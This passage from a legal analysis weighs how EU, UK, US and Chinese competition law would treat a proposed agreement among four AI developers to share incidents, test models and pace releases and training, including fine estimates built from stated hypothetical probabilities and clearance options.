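- **EU:** on 3 June the European Commission decided not to open an investigation.
- **China:** on 17 June the Ministry of Commerce, which then handled merger control, prohibited it.

The lines gave up the whole plan the same day, according to Maritime Professional's *China Strikes Down P3 Network*. The next day, the Federal Maritime Commission's *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014) noted that the US decision allowing the alliance remained in effect unless the lines withdrew the agreement.

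China's main concern was the Asia–Europe routes, where the three companies would have had 46.7% of capacity. The ministry calculated that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of every company's market share, would rise from about 890 to 2,240. Under the US merger guidelines at the time, a market at that level was only moderately concentrated. The ministry also thought the alliance would go far beyond ordinary ship-sharing and squeeze competitors. It rejected several rounds of proposed remedies, the last submitted eight days before the decision.

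National economic interests probably mattered too. Skadden reports that China's shipowners' association worked to block the deal, but notes that the American dissent and a Korean investigation make the ministry's competition concerns more credible.

The ministry left the transatlantic routes out of its review because they involved no affected Chinese ports. The lines could in theory have kept that part of the alliance, but they abandoned the whole alliance. A few weeks later Maersk and MSC announced 2M, a smaller, looser alliance that covered all three sets of routes and began in 2015. China's decision therefore limited the form of the cooperation without ending it. The four developers could respond similarly to a prohibition by keeping the test and the incident reports and dropping the rest.

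P3 is a weaker precedent for an agreement between AI developers than it first appears, because China reviewed it as a merger, whereas the US regulator had reviewed the same plan as an agreement under shipping law. Merger review meant the shipping lines needed China's approval before they could start, so China could stop the plan by refusing. The four developers don't need anyone's approval to sign. An authority that objects to the release clause has to open a case, and the clause may operate for years before there is a decision. The shipping lines also couldn't run a normal Asia–Europe service without Chinese ports, while a US developer with no Chinese customers depends on China much less.

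### What one developer could owe

For an agreement that needs no approval, the strictest regime sets the limit mainly through the threat of fines and damages. According to the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021), the Commission starts with up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the products concerned, usually 15–20% for a cartel, and multiplies this by the number of years the infringement lasted. In cartel cases it adds a one-time "entry fee" of 15–25% of one year's sales, to deter companies from even trying. These sales are normally those in the European Economic Area, according to Skadden's *Fining policy and principles* (2015). The fine can't exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

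Suppose the release and training clauses operate for two years, and the Commission uses 15% for both steps. One of the four developers, with €4 billion of yearly EU sales and €40 billion worldwide, would face:

- **Basic amount:** €4 billion × 15% × 2 years = €1.2 billion
- **Entry fee:** €4 billion × 15% = €600 million
- **Total:** €1.8 billion
- **Maximum:** €40 billion × 10% = €4 billion

At the highest rates, the total would be €3.4 billion, still below the maximum. At 15%, the agreement would have to last more than five and a half years to reach that maximum.

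The developer would probably dispute which sales count. The release clause delays only new models, so if those provide half of its EU sales, it could argue for a fine of €900 million. That argument is much weaker for the training clause, which affects every future model. The method is also odd for a release clause, because it counts the sales a company made, although the harm comes from sales it didn't make.

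The Commission might discount the fine if it considers the case novel. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The fines included a 20% discount because this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit on technical development. The same discount would reduce the developer's fine to €1.44 billion, though this type of case is now less novel.

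Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. The first company to bring the Commission enough evidence can receive full immunity, so a secret side agreement on launch dates would give each developer a strong reason to confess before the others. Immunity is meant for secret cartels, so a party to a published contract might not qualify. A developer that left the agreement would still be at risk for some time, because the Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to start investigating.

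**The UK** maximum is also 10% of worldwide turnover, or €4 billion. For the most serious infringements, the CMA usually starts from 21–30% of relevant UK sales and multiplies that by the number of years the infringement lasted. With yearly UK sales of £600 million, a two-year infringement would lead to a fine of £252 million to £360 million, before any increase for deterrence.

The maximum fine in China, including the fivefold increase for especially serious cases, is €20 billion if SAMR counts worldwide sales. If it counts only Chinese sales and the developer has none, the maximum is 25 million yuan (about €3 million).

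**In the United States**, the maximum criminal fine for a company is $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is higher. Private damages could easily be larger. The *Buist* plaintiffs object to progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026), and a jury would have to put a monetary value on the difference. Suppose 20 million subscribers each lost €20 of value over two years. The court would triple the €400 million loss to €1.2 billion. Each defendant is liable for the whole amount and has no right to recover a share from the others, so one developer might pay a quarter, €300 million, or nearly all of it if the other three settled early for very little.

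European customers can also claim damages, on top of any fine, but they normally receive only compensation for their loss.

### Multiplying by the probabilities

The table below multiplies these amounts by invented probabilities. The Chinese amount is what SAMR would impose if it counted worldwide sales and applied the lowest rate. The US amount is an equal share of the damages.

| Risk for one developer | Amount | Assumed probability | Expected cost |
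|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine | €1.8 billion | 10% | €180 million |
| US damages | €300 million | 20% | €60 million |
| UK fine | About €300 million | 5% | €15 million |
| Chinese fine | €400 million | 1% | €4 million |
| **Total** | | | **€259 million** |

Suppose the agreement is worth €200 million to each developer, because it shares the cost of testing and prevents some expensive accidents. A developer that signs loses €59 million on average, although it has a 90% chance of never paying an EU fine.

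Whether signing is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of an EU fine. The other three risks cost €79 million, so the developer breaks even if that chance is about 6.7%, and signing is worthwhile at 5%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a Commission decision that precisely, so two competent lawyers could give opposite advice on the same contract.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Bradford observes that authorities and claimants in other countries often bring "copycat" cases after the EU acts, so the four risks tend to occur together. If all four occurred and the developer had to pay all the US damages, it would owe €3.7 billion.

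A developer may do better by dropping the two riskiest clauses than by signing everything or nothing. If the incident and testing clauses alone are worth €120 million to each developer and carry almost no legal risk, signing only those clauses is the best choice for the company.

They may not be the best choice for everyone else. If the full agreement reduced the chance of a €10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit would be €10 billion, nearly ten times the four developers' combined expected cost. But most of that benefit would go to people outside the four companies, who don't share the legal risk. Developers might therefore reject an agreement that the public would want them to sign, at least if the added safety was worth as much as customers lost from slower progress.

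### Why the strictest law may not set the limit

Competition authorities choose which cases to pursue. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) counts 225 Commission enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, or about 11 a year for the whole economy, and some of those accepted promises from companies instead of finding an infringement. But the Commission imposed more than €42 billion in fines over the same period, so a company can't dismiss the risk because cases are rare. Four developers with 80% of a market that interests every government would also attract far more attention than an average cartel.

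Authorities have seldom prosecuted companies for cooperating on safety, and none appears to have fined AI developers for it. This record is somewhat reassuring about the incident and testing clauses, which resemble cooperation that other industries have practised for decades. It is weak evidence about the training clause, because there have been hardly any such agreements to prosecute. The diesel case doesn't resolve whether the training clause is lawful either, because those carmakers agreed to do less for public health than they could have done, while the four developers would say they were doing more.

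Loeve and colleagues report that Mistral and other European companies already oppose a slowdown, but Mistral would probably gain customers if the four US developers held their models back. It would have more reason to complain about a common test that customers expected every developer to pass. Companies that buy the models would lose more from a delay, so they may be more likely to complain about the release clause.

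Guidance from an authority before the parties sign could lower the assumed probabilities. But the climate alliances lost many members before any court had ruled against them, so a regime can set the limit without imposing a fine.

A strict authority may also be unable to collect its fines. This hardly protects the developers in Europe, because any of them that left the EU to avoid paying a €1.8 billion fine would lose more than that in sales within six months. A developer with no sales or assets in China could ignore a Chinese fine, unless it hoped to do business there later or belonged to a group that already did.

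### Which regime is strictest for each clause

For US developers without an exemption, US law is probably stricter than EU law on the release and training clauses, despite the Brussels effect. Unlike Article 101, the per se rule allows no safety defence. Executives can also go to prison under US law, and the developers can't leave their home market.

| Clause | Can the parties limit it to some countries? | Probable limit now | Probable limit if Congress exempts it |
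|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Yes, but limiting the content works better | None for security warnings; US and EU law if reports reveal commercial plans | EU law, on commercial plans |
| Testing | Only with difficulty, and with little need | US and EU law, if the test shuts out smaller rivals | EU law, on smaller rivals' access |
| Release | Yes, except for open-weight models | US law | EU law, unless European releases are independent |
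| Training | No | US law | EU law |

An exemption from Congress would therefore free the developers from the US limit but not the EU one. They could avoid the EU limit on the release clause by giving European customers new models first. They couldn't avoid it on the training clause, so the EU would in effect decide whether American companies could agree to slow their training in America.

UK law would rarely be the strictest, because its tests and exemption conditions are close to the EU's and the likely fine is much smaller. It would matter most if the Commission cleared the agreement and the CMA did not. Chinese law has the broadest formal jurisdiction, but China can do very little to enforce it against companies that don't sell there. That would change if the Hangzhou developer joined as a fifth party, because SAMR could then order it to withdraw. The other four might not want to keep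 limiting their own training while a Chinese rival had no limit.

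## Structuring the agreement and seeking clearance

The four developers can lower their legal risk by promising one another less, or by showing an authority the draft before they sign it. Limiting their promises probably matters more, because no authority can clear an agreement worldwide.

### Promising nothing to rivals

The safest design is a unilateral commitment. Each developer writes its own policy on when it will delay a model or slow its training, and follows that policy whatever the others do. None of the four laws on agreements then applies, wherever the developer sells its models. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't.

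That drawback gives developers a reason to add a condition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an Anthropic Institute essay about AI that designs its own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. However, the condition makes the statement look like an offer.

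US law can penalise such an offer even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only real rival. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving its rivals out of its commitment.

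### Putting an evaluator in the middle

Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same evaluator. The evaluator would run the tests, learn every launch date and unreleased capability, and tell each developer only its own result. This would remove much of the risk that rivals learn one another's plans. It would do little to change jurisdiction, because a bank in Frankfurt would still wait just as long for its model.

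Felstead considers a shared auditor more defensible than a formal pact, but notes that one company's failed test could still stop another company's work. The features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an agreement exists.

Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spoke. The danger is that a court will infer a further agreement among the companies at the ends of the spokes. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films. Although there was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the plan, the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the plan needed the others and went along with it.

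The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had sent travel agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%. The Court held that a national court could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part, unless they had distanced themselves from it, reported it or offered other evidence to the contrary.

An evaluator's contracts would look like coordination between the developers if they took effect only once three named rivals had signed, or if the others had to stop when one developer failed its evaluation. The developers' legal position would be much stronger if the evaluator set its own pass mark, accepted any company that applied and let each one leave when it liked. An embedded team working inside two rivals would know both companies' plans, so it would help to use a separate team for each company.

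The developers should also avoid setting up the evaluator as a jointly owned company. Some countries could treat that as a merger and require approval before the evaluator starts work. China stopped the P3 shipping alliance this way.

### An open standard or a public rule

The testing clause could become an open technical standard. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally falls outside Article 101 if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. A published safety test could meet all these conditions, but the release clause couldn't because it makes passing the test compulsory.

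An open standard may increase the number of authorities with jurisdiction, because European and Chinese developers could join. But each authority would have a much weaker case, so an open standard is usually still worthwhile. The larger drawback is that standards bodies often take years to agree, and by then the models will have changed.

The training clause is of little use unless everyone complies, so a government rule is the best design for it. The developers would give up control over the rule's content and timing, and the rule would protect them abroad only for conduct it required.

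A cautious version of the four-developer agreement would combine these designs. The evaluator would receive the incident reports, remove any commercial plans and pass on the rest. The test would become an open standard, and each developer would adopt its own release policy. The developers would drop the training clause and ask Congress to legislate. But each developer could then abandon its release policy as soon as a rival launched a better model, which the original release clause was meant to prevent.

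### Advice from Brussels and London

The European Commission can send companies a guidance letter about a novel question of competition law. Its notice on informal guidance, revised in 2022, requires that existing law not already answer the question clearly and that an answer be useful beyond the companies' own interests. A pacing agreement is novel, but companies can ask only about one they plan to make, not a hypothetical one.

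The notice sets no deadline for an answer. The Commission publishes its letters with business secrets removed. A letter doesn't bind the EU courts or national authorities, and the Commission can still investigate later, but it won't normally fine companies that relied on the letter in good faith.

The Commission first adopted such a notice in 2004 but appears to have issued no letters under it until July 2025. Of the first two letters, one concerned port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together, and the other concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. Both involved companies cooperating as buyers, so neither is much of a precedent for an agreement to delay a product. The Commission can work faster in an emergency, as it did in April 2020 when it sent drug makers a comfort letter about cooperating to prevent shortages of hospital medicines.

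The Commission can also declare in a formal decision that Article 101 doesn't apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. National authorities and courts could not contradict that decision, so it would protect companies far more than a letter would. But companies can't apply for one, and the Commission seems never to have made one. Von der Leyen's support for pacing makes such a decision conceivable, though still unlikely.

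The UK's Competition and Markets Authority generally expects companies to assess their own agreements. It can publish short opinions on novel cooperation between competitors, but the known examples date from 2010 and 2012, when its predecessor considered joint buying by wholesalers and payments to landowners for rural broadband.

The CMA has been much more open to environmental agreements since October 2023. Companies can bring it a draft, and it publishes its advice. It doesn't expect to fine companies that raised their agreement with it and followed its advice. It has advised the Fairtrade Foundation and the environmental charity WWF on plans involving supermarkets. AI safety falls outside this policy, but the developers could ask the CMA to extend it, since their agreement would also be meant to benefit mainly the wider public. Courts could still disagree with the advice, so the hospital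 in Leeds could sue anyway.

### Advice from Washington and Beijing

In a business review letter, the US Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. It publishes both the request and its answer. The department can change its position later, but it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct that a company had fully disclosed in a request. This protection is valuable because executives can be imprisoned for criminal antitrust violations.

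According to ProMarket, requests for the Justice Department's business review letters most often concern joint ventures and sharing business information. The closest precedent for the incident clause is a 2014 letter in which the department raised no objection to a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions and publishes them too. It can withdraw an opinion, but it won't act against a company for relying on it in good faith.

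Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that both procedures often take months, while researchers may need to warn a rival within days. This is a good objection to asking about each warning separately, but a weaker one to seeking clearance for a standing arrangement, because one letter could cover years of incident reports. The agencies can also work faster. In 2020 they promised to try to answer requests about the pandemic within a week.

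A favourable answer from either agency wouldn't stop state attorneys-general or private plaintiffs from suing. Both procedures cover only proposed conduct, so they couldn't protect the work OpenAI had already begun with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

**China's** Anti-Monopoly Law has no procedure for clearing an agreement between competitors in advance. Companies can approach SAMR informally, but there seems to be no public record of it clearing a comparable agreement this way, and an encouraging reply would probably not bind the agency. US developers without Chinese customers might do better not to ask, since a request would draw SAMR's attention and suggest that they thought Chinese law applied. If the Hangzhou developer joined, it should consult SAMR before signing.

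Because the EU, UK and US authorities publish their answers, a request to one is likely to become known to the others. The developers should therefore describe the agreement the same way to all three.

### The missing US guidelines

General guidance could spare companies some of these requests. In 2000 the US agencies issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. On 23 February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance, with a deadline of 24 April. Their announcement mentioned algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations, but not AI safety. According to Just Security, several groups, including the research organisation RAND, asked the agencies to cover AI security risks.

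The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports. Several antitrust experts on its panel wanted safe harbours back. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

Restoring the old text would do little for the four developers. Its main safe harbour covered collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market, and it excluded agreements that are illegal per se. Felstead asks for a statement of when the agencies would analyse a pause under the rule of reason, which would be more useful. The statement would have no legal force abroad, but European officials might find its reasoning persuasive, particularly on sharing security information.

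### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The main argument for an exemption is that agency guidance can't stop private lawsuits. It appears in a Just Security article by people who developed an earlier legislative proposal and gave input on the current bill. In 2014 the US agencies said antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the following year.

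The article also cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum about distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. He said antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter it.

The current bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. It would exempt two kinds of conduct:

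- **Sharing:** companies could exchange information or assistance about listed security risks.
- **Delays and limits:** companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, provided that they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The listed risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. They could start without approval as soon as they had given notice. The attorney general could still seek an injunction if they failed to prove their defence, or if their conduct was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

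The incident clause and a release clause aimed at a named danger both fit the bill's terms well. The training clause fits less easily. The bill's list includes self-improving AI only if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms, and a general limit on computing power may not be specific enough.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists market allocation and boycotts as conduct that would stay illegal, but the bill's express exclusion of them applies only to sharing. For delays and limits, the main safeguard is the companies' purpose, so courts might have to decide whether four developers that staggered their launches did so to reduce risk or to divide the market.

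Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators made an earlier attempt through the annual defence bill and at one point secured a narrow exemption. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Law360 reports that companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The charge is more plausible against that request than against the Senate bill, which puts the burden of proof on the companies. But the bill still gives critics grounds for suspicion, because the same delay can reduce a danger and protect a market leader, and an outsider can't easily tell which purpose came first. The bill would also keep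 the companies' notices secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can fix an outdated statute. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Preferring guidance makes sense for the incident and testing clauses, but less so for the release and training clauses, where a private plaintiff could sue for triple damages despite the guidance.

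Felstead suggests a middle course of amending the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act. For qualifying joint research, the Act replaces the per se rule with the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they were demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. For the hypothetical class of 20 million subscribers, limiting damages to the actual loss would reduce them from €1.2 billion to €400 million.

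Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks the waiver debate understates what companies can already do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Miller's view seems right for incident reports and shared tests, but much less so for a common limit on training.

None of these proposals would change EU, UK or Chinese law. The Senate bill might even make a European case against the companies easier, because the Commission could demand a copy of their notice, which would describe the restriction in their own words. Felstead's conditions would help more abroad than immunity, because a time limit and regular review would support the argument that the restriction goes no further than necessary, as Article 101(3) requires.

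### The four clauses in four jurisdictions

The table assumes that all four parties are US developers with customers in the EU and the UK and no direct customers in China.

| Clause | EU jurisdiction | UK jurisdiction | Chinese jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | Main uncertainty | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Doubtful, unless European staff handle reports or the reports reveal launch plans | Doubtful, with the same exceptions for UK staff and launch plans | Unlikely | Yes | Whether reports reveal commercial plans | Reports through an evaluator, with a US business review letter |
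| Testing | Possible, as part of a scheme with the release clause | Possible, for the same reason | Unlikely | Yes | Whether smaller rivals can use the test | An open standard |
| Release | Almost certain | Almost certain | Possible, through cloud services or open-weight models | Yes | How much of the delay the clause causes | Each developer's own policy, or a statute |
| Training | Probable, if the limit is binding | Probable, if the limit is binding | Speculative | Yes | How fast each developer would otherwise have grown | A statute that sets each company's limit |

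### Common mistakes

If the United States grants an exemption, the developers should still consult the Commission and the CMA before they sign. Setting a later start date in the contract does not remove the need to consult first, because competition law applies to the agreement from the day they sign it.

If a government wants developers to delay their models, the developers should ask for a binding rule that describes the delay and the penalty for refusing, rather than treat a summit signature as an order. If officials decline, the developers will at least know that they can't rely on compulsion as a defence.

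Announcing an agreement before taking advice is risky because private plaintiffs can sue over the announcement faster than any authority is likely to answer a request for clearance. In *Buist*, they sued within six days.

If the contract excludes the EU from the release clause, the developers' lawyers should check after the first few launches whether the exclusion has changed how models are released there. If all four developers still release every model in Frankfurt on the day the evaluator approves it, the Commission will probably disregard the exclusion.
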